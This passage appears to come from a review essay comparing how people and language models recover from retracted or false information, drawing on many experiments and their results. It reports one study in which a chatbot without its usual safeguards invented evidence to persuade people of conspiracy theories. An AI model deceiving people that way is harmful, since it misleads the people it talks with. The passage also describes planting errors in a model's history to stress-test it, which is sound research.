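The largest success comes from an experiment in which a chatbot supplied the falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed it with a language model that was instructed to argue for or against the theory and allowed to invent evidence. In the first study, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1.

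People who had heard the case for the theory then received a correction in two stages. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to find and rebut each false claim in it. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In a second study with standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant in that study was 49% confident at the start that the government was spreading chemtrails to control behaviour, 99% confident after the chatbot's argument, and 10% confident after the correction, which explained among other things that the trails are ordinary condensation.

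The false argument may still have influenced participants whose ratings ended below where they started, because the correction also supplied new evidence against the theory. A fair baseline would be people who heard evidence against the theory without first hearing the case for it. The closest group heard only arguments against the theory, and its final rating was about 6 points lower than the corrected group's in the first study and about 10 points lower in the second. The two groups' conversations differed in other ways, including the permission to invent evidence, so these gaps are only weak evidence of residual influence. Participants also gave their final rating straight after the correction, whereas Greenspan and Loftus waited a week.

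In a fourth study, participants who had heard arguments against a theory then had a corrective conversation. Their belief in the theory stayed lower afterward, so the corrections did not simply push people back toward their earlier opinion. This is some evidence that claim-by-claim correction can avoid over-retraction.

### What the successful debriefings share

The successful corrections made clear exactly which information was false. Greenspan and Loftus provide the clearest evidence that this matters, because the same people stopped believing the detail the researchers named but still believed the one the researchers left out. The outcome debriefings in the suicide-note experiments and Miketta's debriefings show that being specific is not enough. The more successful methods also addressed something that would otherwise have sustained the belief. McFarland and colleagues removed the question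 of what the real score was, Ross and colleagues explained how the belief might survive, and Costello and colleagues had a model answer each supporting argument individually.

None of these experiments fully separates the effects of the different parts of a debriefing. Costello and colleagues combined a disclosure with a rebuttal and did not test either alone. Longer corrections also give people more time to think and make it more obvious which answer the researcher considers right.

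The effort a correction requires may also matter. McFarland and colleagues suggested that a process debriefing depends on people making an effort to correct themselves, while a revised outcome debriefing may not. Some researchers recommend asking people to think of reasons why the opposite might be true. But Miketta cites a finding by Nestler (2010) that this can weaken a discredited belief when people have to think of a few reasons and leave it intact when they have to think of many. If good counterarguments are hard to find, supplying them is probably safer.

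### Possible counterparts for language models

Each of these methods has a rough equivalent in a model's context window. The table applies them to the example of the traveller who wrongly said the ferry does not run on Sundays, which led the chatbot to plan a Monday return. The last column contains hypotheses, since a method that works on people may not work on a model.

Researchers cannot delete a false statement from a person's memory as they can from a model's context window. The closest equivalent in these experiments is a control group that never received the false information.

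| Method used with people | Result in people | Possible intervention on a model | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome debriefing ("that was wrong") | False impressions of ability largely survived in the experiments of Ross and colleagues | Add a message saying that the claim about Sundays was wrong | The error loses some of its effect, but residual influence remains |
| Process debriefing | Generally removed false self-perceptions | Also explain that the Monday plan came from the error and may bias later answers | Residual influence falls further, especially if the model reasons in writing |
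| Naming or rebutting each falsehood | Worked for the camera but not the unnamed jacket in the study by Greenspan and Loftus; reversed the rise in belief found by Costello and colleagues | List the false claim and everything derived from it, including the extra hotel night, and correct each item | The listed errors disappear, while derived errors missing from the list persist |
| Replacement answer | Helped in Johnson and Seifert's fire story, but a later comparison was inconclusive | Supply the Sunday timetable along with the correction | The model relies less on the old claim because it has another answer to use |
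| Advance warning | Failed for false feedback, but generally helped in memory studies | Tell the model beforehand that the traveller's claims about timetables may be wrong | The warning helps mainly when the model can check the claim against something else |
| None | No human equivalent | Delete the false claim and the plan built on it | Answers return to the clean baseline if no remaining text depends on the error |

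## Experiments that withdraw a premise or correct an assumption

The simplest test of retraction in a language model is to send it a message that withdraws a claim and adds nothing else, much like an outcome debriefing. Park and colleagues sent such messages to ten open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered the same question before and after the withdrawal, with the whole conversation still in its context.

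### Withdrawing one reason when another remains

In the simplest of the four tasks, the model chooses one of three candidates. It must choose whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the right answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement "B has priority" and asks again. The right answer is still B, now because B has the highest score. In a paired version, A scores 9 and B scores 7, so the same withdrawal changes the right answer from B to A.

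Before the withdrawal, the models almost never made a mistake. After it, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same, which means they often over-retracted. Results varied widely between models, as the table shows. In the columns marked "with a reason", the model wrote a brief reason before its second answer.

| Model | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with a reason | Should change, with a reason |
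|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 87.5% | 13.4% | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.2% | 99.9% | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.3% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
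| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Average | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |

OLMo-3-7B's results are almost exactly what a model would produce if it ruled out the candidate who had lost priority and then chose the higher scorer of the other two. It was not guessing, because a random choice among the three candidates would be right a third of the time in either column.

Some of the models' written reasons show this mistake. In one case, S had priority and scored 837, while X scored 774 and U scored 701. After the user withdrew S's priority, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B both correctly said that the highest score now decided the outcome, but then wrote that "X has the highest score at 774". They had excluded S altogether instead of removing only its priority. Park and colleagues picked this case because so many answers to it were wrong, so it doesn't show how common the error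 is.

### Why a test needs both kinds of case

In the paired version of that case, S scored 774 and X scored 837. The two Gemma models chose X again, and this time X was right. A model could give this answer whether it compared all three scores or ruled out S before comparing.

A test that includes only cases where the answer should change would therefore count over-retraction as success. Park and colleagues point out this gap in two earlier benchmarks. ReviseQA removes premises only when the removal changes the answer, and DeltaLogic treats "unknown" as the right answer whenever a supporting premise is removed. If the answer should stay the same in every case, a model could pass by ignoring every withdrawal.

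The results on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, suggest that withdrawing a premise can push models toward answering "unknown" whichever premise is removed. The models judged whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown given some premises, and were right 63.1% of the time at first. They were right 81.3% of the time after a withdrawal that made "unknown" the right answer, but only 30.9% of the time when the answer should have stayed true or false. The withdrawn premise could even be irrelevant, as when the premises imply that Milo the cat is an animal and the user withdraws the statement that Anna is a teacher. Qwen3-32B, nearly perfect at choosing candidates, fell from 82.2% to 40.8% in these cases. The 500 FOLIO test problems are variants of only 24 originals, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

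Another error occurred on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles built from facts and rules. In one case, after the user withdrew all the support for a statement, Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement "cannot be derived" but then answered "false" instead of "unknown", treating the withdrawal of a claim as a denial.

Over-retraction was not the main error on every task. In bAbI, a set of short stories about where people are, the models were right less often when the answer should change (56.4%) than when it should stay the same (64.5%). For example, a story might say that Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden. If the user withdraws the second report, the answer should change from the garden to the kitchen. This requires going back to an earlier report, which may be harder than comparing the remaining scores or answering "unknown".

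Park and colleagues compared each model's accuracy before and after the withdrawal but did not run a clean baseline. The figures therefore include some errors that the models might have made anyway, especially in the logic tasks, where many first answers were already wrong.

### Reasoning, reminders and training

Gonçalves and colleagues proposed that people find retractions hard because they require an extra step of reasoning. If the same is true of language models, room to reason should help. When models wrote a brief reason, their accuracy in cases where the answer should stay rose from 46.7% to 74.5% on the candidate task, and by 13 to 23 percentage points on the other three. The gain varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 97.5% on the candidate task, while Mistral-7B went from 5.4% to 9.0%. Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate when the answer should change.

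Reminders had much less effect. With five of the models, Park and colleagues added an instruction between the withdrawal and the repeated question. In some versions, they told the model to judge from the remaining evidence and to keep its earlier answer if that evidence still supported it. In others, they asked for an independent judgement, and one of these versions included the warning "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred." That warning is close to a process debriefing because it identifies the bias.

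When the models answered directly, the instructions about remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across the four tasks in cases where the answer should not change. Instructions asking for an independent judgement raised it by 1.8 points, and general advice to answer carefully by 1.4. When the models also wrote a reason, the gains were 1.8, 0.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. The comparison answers came from separately generated conversations, so differences this small could be noise. The results offer little support for the idea that explaining the bias to a model works as well as explaining it to a person, at least for models of this size.

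Training made the largest difference. Park and colleagues trained the same five models on correct answers to questions that followed a withdrawal. All five then scored at least 98.8% on candidate-task questions whose answer should stay the same. Training separately on each of the other tasks raised accuracy on that task by 32 to 53 points on average. But models trained only on the candidate task improved by just 2 to 6 points on the others, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on FOLIO fell from 16.4% to 5.6%.

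This limited transfer suggests that the models learned something narrower than how to reassess evidence. Every withdrawal in the candidate task removes the priority, so a model can always get the second answer right by choosing the highest score, without working out what the user withdrew.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between prompting and training. In its benchmark, BeliefTrack, models discover rules and diagnose circuits over many turns, and a program checks their conclusions at each turn. The benchmark measures three kinds of failure: failing to keep a conclusion that still holds, failing to update one that no longer holds, and letting irrelevant material interfere. Telling the models to track their beliefs helped little, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training, cut the failures by an average of 70.9%.

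Park and colleagues also tested what the second answer depends on. They blocked the last position of the prompt, where the model begins its reply, from attending to the original evidence or to the model's earlier answer. On the candidate task, in cases where the answer should stay, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 points, while blocking the earlier answer changed it by an average of only 0.9 points. However, the effect of blocking the earlier answer varied widely between models. Qwen3-4B improved by 22.2 points, and Gemma-3-4B got worse by 17.9.

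On FOLIO, blocking both had little effect. The models may already have stored the necessary information at later positions, as in Li's cancel-or-deny test. They may also have been answering "unknown" by default, which requires no premises. Blocking a single position cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Correcting a guess about what the user wants

Park and colleagues withdrew premises that the user had supplied. In ordinary conversations, a model often has to retract its own guess about an incomplete request. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split the requirements of a task across several messages and found that models did worse than when they received the whole request at once. The models often made assumptions early and then failed to recover. As a control, the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message. Models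 did better with the list than with separate messages, so breaking up the wording could not explain the whole loss.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, studied what remains of an early assumption after the user explicitly corrects it. In their example, a user asks for a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant writes it on the assumption that the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem on a failed rollout. The assistant adds root causes but still plays down the failure, as a board memo might.

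Lin and colleagues, at Meta, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, along with some harder ones written by hand. They gave the models the same information in different orders. When the clarification came before the ambiguous request, Pro satisfied the request in 50.0% of cases and Flash in 55.4%. When the ambiguous request came first, those figures fell to 42.8% and 45.7%. Both models did best with a version that contained the full request, at 54.2% and 62.3%. The researchers acknowledge that these differences could partly reflect a general sensitivity to the order of information.

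They therefore also scored each final answer for traces of the abandoned interpretation, such as its wording or structure. The table's success rates and trace scores come from conversations where the ambiguous request came first. The last two columns come from a separate experiment.

| Task | Success | Trace score | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
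| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

Code had the most traces of the corrected assumption. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because an early assumption in a program can determine its interfaces and data formats, so a local edit does not remove it. Whether the models acknowledged a correction was also a poor guide to whether they acted on it. They acknowledged corrections to code more often than they acted on them, but did the reverse with writing, where they often revised the text without mentioning the correction.

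In a comparison of ways to carry the conversation forward, only 1.2% of answers scored 2 or more for traces of the old interpretation when the model kept the full history, so obvious traces can't account for most of the failed answers. Coding may have been the hardest task regardless of the early ambiguity, but the breakdown by task has no baseline without that ambiguity to check this against.

Reasoning helped in the experiments of Park and colleagues but made little difference here. Asking the models to think step by step raised success only from 43.2% to 44.3% and the trace score only from 0.177 to 0.182. Asking them to keep several interpretations in view raised the trace score to 1.029, perhaps because the rejected interpretation then stayed in the text.

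Lin and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, which they call rollback, they followed the clarification with an instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the trace score fell from 0.100 to zero. Rollback is still a verbal correction, because the old text stays in the context, but it includes instructions for handling everything the model derived from the error.

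The other remedy was meant to prevent the assumption from forming. A model that answered directly committed to a wrong interpretation in 40.0% of cases and had a trace score of 1.20. Listing its assumptions before answering lowered these to 27.3% and 0.82. Asking a question first eliminated the wrong commitments but left a trace score of 0.40. A two-phase policy, in which the model resolved the ambiguity before answering the clarified request, reduced both to zero. These results are good evidence for asking questions early, but they show little about retraction because the model had no mistaken answer of its own to retract.

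There is also little data on the remedies. Lin and colleagues ran only 200 trials for this part of the study and divided them among several experiments, so a gain of ten percentage points may represent a handful of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers, including its own. A judge from the same model family may miss assumptions it would also make, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ratings. They note that traces in the structure of code are especially hard to detect.

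### When new clues rule out an earlier answer

Questions with a single right answer don't need such a judge. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, asked 18 models about 6,822 videos. The user might ask, "Which object in this video am I thinking of?", and give clues, such as that the object collides with something blue. Each question had two to seven true clues that together identified one answer. The models saw 24 frames from the video at the start, and these stayed in the context throughout.

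As in the work of Laban and colleagues, the clues came in one message, as either prose or a list, or one per turn. Average accuracy was 50.0% with the list and 39.3% with one clue per turn. The user never said anything false, so any wrong answer in the conversation came from the model.

Suresh and colleagues tested models in conversations with seven clues about CLEVRER, a set of animated videos of colliding objects. In 87.2% of first replies, the models named an answer even though several still fitted the clue. When a new clue ruled out an answer that had been reasonable until then, the 14 open-weight models repeated that answer in 29% to 65% of turns, and the four commercial models in 15% to 29%.

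Models that repeated a refuted answer less often did not necessarily find a consistent answer more often. GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, repeated the refuted answer least often, in 14.7% of these turns. It moved to an answer consistent with all the clues in 53.8% and did neither in the remaining 31.5%. Grok-4.3 repeated the refuted answer in 20.7% of turns but found a consistent answer in 61.7%.

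The longer a model had repeated a wrong answer, the less likely it was to abandon it. Averaged over the 18 models, the chance that a model changed its answer on the next turn was 61.5% after one wrong reply and 23.5% after four or more in a row. Difficult questions probably explain part of this, because they produce both longer runs of errors and fewer recoveries.

To separate the effect of the replies from the difficulty of the questions, Suresh and colleagues rewrote the earlier replies and had the model generate only the final answer. Replacing every reply with a neutral "Noted." raised accuracy in four of six models, by 2.5 to 8.8 percentage points. LLaVA-Video-7B showed no clear change, and Kimi-VL-A3B got much worse because it copied "Noted." as its final answer to about two thirds of the questions. Replacing the replies with a consistent wrong answer lowered accuracy in all six models,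 by 2.2 points in GPT-4.1 and 28.9 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

A smaller experiment with 150 questions suggests that committing to a wrong answer lowers accuracy more than other false text does. Compared with the reply "Noted.", a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 24.7 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 22.7 in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy also fell by 6 points in GPT-4.1, but that could be due to chance. Replies that described the video falsely but said the model would wait to give an answer lowered accuracy by 15.3 points in InternVL3.5-8B and did not lower it in the other two models. Commitment may not explain the whole difference, because the replies also varied in length and wording.

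### Telling the model that its answer was wrong

A clue can correct an earlier answer only if the model notices that the two conflict. Suresh and colleagues also tested a direct correction, in which the user names the earlier answer, says it is wrong and asks the model to revise it using all the clues. The user did this either once, just before the last clue, or after every wrong reply. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers on 150 questions, or 100 for LLaVA-Video-7B.

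| Conversation | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | GPT-4.1 | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43.3% | 28.7% | 46.7% | 15.0% |
| Correction before the last clue | 46.0% | 40.0% | 49.3% | 16.0% |
| Correction after every wrong reply | 46.7% | 33.3% | 52.7% | – |
| No correction, but without the model's earlier replies | 48.7% | 38.7% | 51.3% | 37.0% |

A single correction clearly helped InternVL3.5-8B. The gains in Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4.1 were small enough to be due to chance. In all three models, the correction worked about as well as removing the earlier replies from the context. In LLaVA-Video-7B, the correction had almost no effect, while removing the replies more than doubled accuracy.

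The tie is less impressive because the corrections gave the model extra information. The user had to know which answers were wrong, and each correction ruled out one answer. A fair baseline would include that information but leave out the model's wrong reply. Users can rarely supply this information, and a general instruction does not replace it. When the researchers told Qwen3-VL-8B to ignore its earlier answers, without saying whether they were wrong, accuracy on 300 conversations fell from 58.0% to 54.7%.

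### Larger models and reasoning models

The video study includes the newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, though both are older than the strongest systems of late 2026. To compare models of different ability, Suresh and colleagues expressed the accuracy lost when clues were spread over several turns as a percentage of each model's accuracy with a single prose message. The loss averaged 21.8%. It was 6.3% for o3 and 8.0% for Grok-4.3, both of which reasoned at length before answering, and about 19% for GPT-4.1 and for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger open-weight model than any that Park and colleagues tested, lost 26.4% with its reasoning switched off.

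This pattern suggests that extended reasoning protects against early errors more than model size or recency does. However, the comparison covers only a few models from different companies, and nobody tested the same model with reasoning on and off. GPT-5.4 with reasoning might do as well as o3, or better.

### Checking whether an answer depends on the evidence

Suresh and colleagues greyed out parts of the video to test more directly than accuracy alone can whether a model went back to the evidence or reached the right answer some other way. They greyed out frames that showed the relevant events in one condition and the same number of other frames in another. If an answer depends on the evidence, losing the relevant frames should do more harm.

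When all the clues were in one prose message, losing the relevant frames lowered accuracy by 15.0 points more than losing other frames, on average across seven models. The difference was 5.7 points with one clue per turn, and rose to 13.7 after the researchers deleted the model's earlier replies. Accuracy was also lower with one clue per turn, which left less room for it to fall when frames were lost. But in these models, accuracy was lower by less than a third, while the difference was smaller by more than half.

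All seven models relied less on the video when their own replies were in the context. The drop was smallest in o3, whose dependence on the relevant frames fell from 19.2 to 15.7 points. The test measures dependence over many questions, so it cannot show whether a model rechecked the video before any particular answer.

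## Experiments that plant errors in the model's history

Suresh and colleagues rewrote a model's earlier replies to separate the effect of those replies from the difficulty of the questions. Other researchers have designed entire experiments around planted errors. They choose the number and kind of errors, and can ask the same question with a correct history for comparison.

### A running sum with wrong totals in its history

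Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user sends a word, and the model looks up its number and replies with the new total:

S(t) = S(t−1) + D(k)

Here S(t) is the total after turn t, and D(k) is the number for the word k. If the total is 20 and the user sends "doubt", which stands for −64, the right reply is −44. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

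Long tasks would often fail even if the model never got worse during them. If it gets each turn right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t turns without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per turn, it would complete 100 turns without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but turn 100 would be no more likely to go wrong than turn 1.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

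A later turn has a longer history than the first, and that history contains more of the model's errors. To separate the effects of length and errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them were wrong. When none were wrong, any decline in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from length. Any further decline as the share of wrong replies rose was self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors when the history contains the model's own errors.

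Accuracy fell with both the length of the history and the share of errors in it, but only the effect of length shrank in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, yet their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt, since the most likely continuation of a series of wrong totals is another wrong total.

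The difficulty of each step matters too. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, but had trouble when they had to do both and keep a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter that only goes up by one stayed correct where this running total failed.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that this evidence comes from injected histories with no environment, so a wrong total had no consequences outside the text. Sinha and colleagues also read failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. That is weaker evidence because nobody reran those tasks with a clean history.

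Planting wrong answers to harder questions also lowers performance. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted them either as the model's earlier replies or as the user's suggestion. They report performance drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for strong models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The coding test used only problems that each model had already failed once. Repeating a mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least a further 14%.

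### When the model reasons before each answer

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the earlier replies were wrong, even when all of them were.

The researchers offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards right answers may weaken the tendency to simply continue the text, and the software deletes each turn's reasoning before the next turn, which may weaken the link between turns. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. All the words were still in the user's messages, so a model could work out the total without using its own replies. If that is what happened, the models avoided the errors by not using their earlier answers, which works only when the rest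 of the context is enough to answer the question.

Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the researchers prompted them to think step by step. The researchers had to keep the models' earlier reasoning in the history, because the models stopped reasoning without it, so the planted errors came with faulty reasoning.

When asked to recheck the previous total before each update, the Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner because they wrote so much. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Gemma 3 12B improved when the researchers cut the history to the most recent turns. Cutting the history suits a running sum, which needs only the last total and the next word, but would fail on tasks that depend on older information.

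### A failed solution to a hard problem

Reasoning models did much worse in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 11 reasoning models a problem with a failed draft solution, and asked them to check the draft step by step, state whether it was correct, and then solve the problem. The eight tasks covered contest mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and arithmetic puzzles. The drafts were real failed attempts by the three open-weight models that did best on each task, and the researchers kept only problems that those models solved some of the time.

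The table shows accuracy on three of the tasks: 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), 132 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 653 puzzles from the Game of 24. The "none" columns are the clean baseline. The researchers tested the commercial models only on contest mathematics.

| Model | HMMT 2025: none | HMMT 2025: one wrong draft | GPQA: none | GPQA: one wrong draft | Game of 24: none | Game of 24: one wrong draft |
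|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 100.0% | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 49.4% | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 35.3% | 75.4% | 46.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 58.2% | 35.7% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 16.9% | 78.3% | 41.6% |
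| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 78.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 47.8% | 27.1% | 76.3% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 19.6% | 10.1% | 21.3% | 14.7% | 40.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama-8B | 10.4% | 7.4% | 31.5% | 20.7% | 35.3% | 5.4% |

Every open-weight model lost accuracy on all three tasks. The commercial models lost much less. GPT-5's drop of 6.3 points on HMMT equals 21 of its 336 attempts, and on the 2024 contest it did slightly better with the wrong draft than without it. The two Gemini models solved almost every HMMT 2025 problem either way, so these problems may have been too easy to show an effect. All three commercial models are older than the strongest systems of late 2026.

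More than half of GPT-OSS-20B's drop on HMMT came from the instruction to check the faulty draft. When Cheng and colleagues left that instruction out, the model scored 42.3% with the same drafts, and it also did better on the other three mathematics contests. But the instruction helped Nemotron-32B on GPQA, where the model scored 49.4% with it and 39.4% without it.

### How a new attempt inherits the shape of an old one

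Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test what the models took from the drafts. A player gets four numbers from 1 to 13 and must make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number once. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation at every fork. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other.

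For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 8 and the draft is (8 − 4) × 6 + 3, which makes 27. A second attempt, (8 − 4) × 6 − 3, makes 21, but it changes only one operator, so it is one edit away from the draft. The correct solution, (8 − 6) × (3 × 4), groups the numbers differently and is several edits away.

When the models saw the wrong draft, their new attempts were closer to it than the attempts they made without seeing it. Cheng and colleagues use the term "contextual drag" for this effect, in which a failed attempt in the context makes new attempts more similar to it in structure. The prompt had allowed the model to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but removing that permission did not change the pattern.

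This influence may not be specific to errors. Nam and colleagues found that models given a sample solution tended to repeat its approach and explored fewer alternatives, even when the sample was correct. Copying the approach of a correct sample does little harm, so the influence shows up in accuracy scores only when the sample is wrong.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

If the models were misled only because they took the draft to be correct, a reliable warning should have fixed the problem. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test, warning the models several times in the prompt that the draft's final answer was incorrect and should not be copied. They also picked out the original runs in which the model itself had judged the draft to be wrong. The table shows the HMMT 2025 results. The last column gives the clean baseline in brackets because some problems dropped out of that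 comparison.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled wrong | Wrong draft, judged wrong by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 85.7% (80.4%) |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 59.2% | 72.1% (63.1%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% (60.5%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 33.9% (57.2%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 51.4% (50.3%) |
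| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 33.9% | 46.3% (46.5%) |

The label helped four of the six models, though none returned to its clean baseline. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it. In the Game of 24, the models' attempts were also closer to the labelled draft than their clean attempts were.

The label was only a partial retraction, however. It withdrew the final answer without identifying the faulty step, and the prompt still allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. In Greenspan and Loftus's memory experiments, people gave up the false detail that the researchers named but kept another that went unmentioned. A label that identified the faulty step might work better on models too, but Cheng and colleagues did not test one.

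On one task, a set of multiple-choice exam questions called MMLU-Redux, five of the six models scored 4 to 13 points higher with a draft correctly labelled as wrong than with no draft. As with the corrections that Suresh and colleagues tested, the label gave the models extra information by ruling out one answer.

When the models had detected the error themselves, five of the six roughly matched or exceeded their HMMT baseline. GPT-OSS-20B remained 23 points below its baseline, so a model can recognise an error and still be influenced by it. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B also fell 9 to 12 points short after correctly rejecting the draft. These comparisons probably overstate how well the models recover, because a model is more likely to spot the mistake in runs where it understands the problem.

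### Filtering, rewriting and retraining

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways to remove errors from the draft before the model used it. In the rewriting method, the model corrected the draft, then solved the problem with the corrected version in its context. In the filtering method, the model first wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft. It then kept only the draft steps that seemed correct and fitted the strategy, and used them to solve the problem.

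Filtering worked better on GPQA, where all six models scored no more than 3.5 points below their clean baselines. After rewriting, they scored 11 to 31 points below. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the draft keeps misleading the model as it rewrites, whereas filtering uses a strategy that comes from a clean start. But on HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B scored 62.2% after rewriting and 45.8% after filtering, so neither method was reliably better.

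Some models did better after cleaning than with no draft. Nemotron-32B reached 92.0% on HMMT after filtering, compared with 80.4% without a draft. Both methods use the model several times per problem, and the baseline uses it once, so the extra computation may account for some of the improvement.

The researchers also retrained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it found an error. They built 40,000 examples in which the model rejects a wrong draft and then solves the problem as if it had never seen one. In another 40,000, it accepts a correct draft and reuses the answer. With a wrong draft, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 17.5% to 40.6% after retraining. Accuracy on the three other contests rose by 2 to 7 percentage points, and the model stayed below its original clean baseline on all four.

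Retraining also made correct drafts less useful. With a correct solution in its context, the original model solved 76.8% of the HMMT 2025 problems, while the retrained model solved 49.1%, fewer than the 58.6% the original model solved with no draft. The retrained model may have been discarding sound solutions, a form of over-retraction, or the training may have made it worse at mathematics in general. Testing the retrained model with no draft would help distinguish these explanations.

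Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores by 2 to 5 points when it was given wrong drafts. Nam and colleagues had more success when they also planted synthetic errors in the training conversations. Their small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, did 43% to 60% better in misleading contexts than models they trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

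### Altering one step of the model's reasoning

Researchers can also insert an error while the model is still working on its answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution and had another model insert a mistake. The first model then continued as though it had written the altered text itself.

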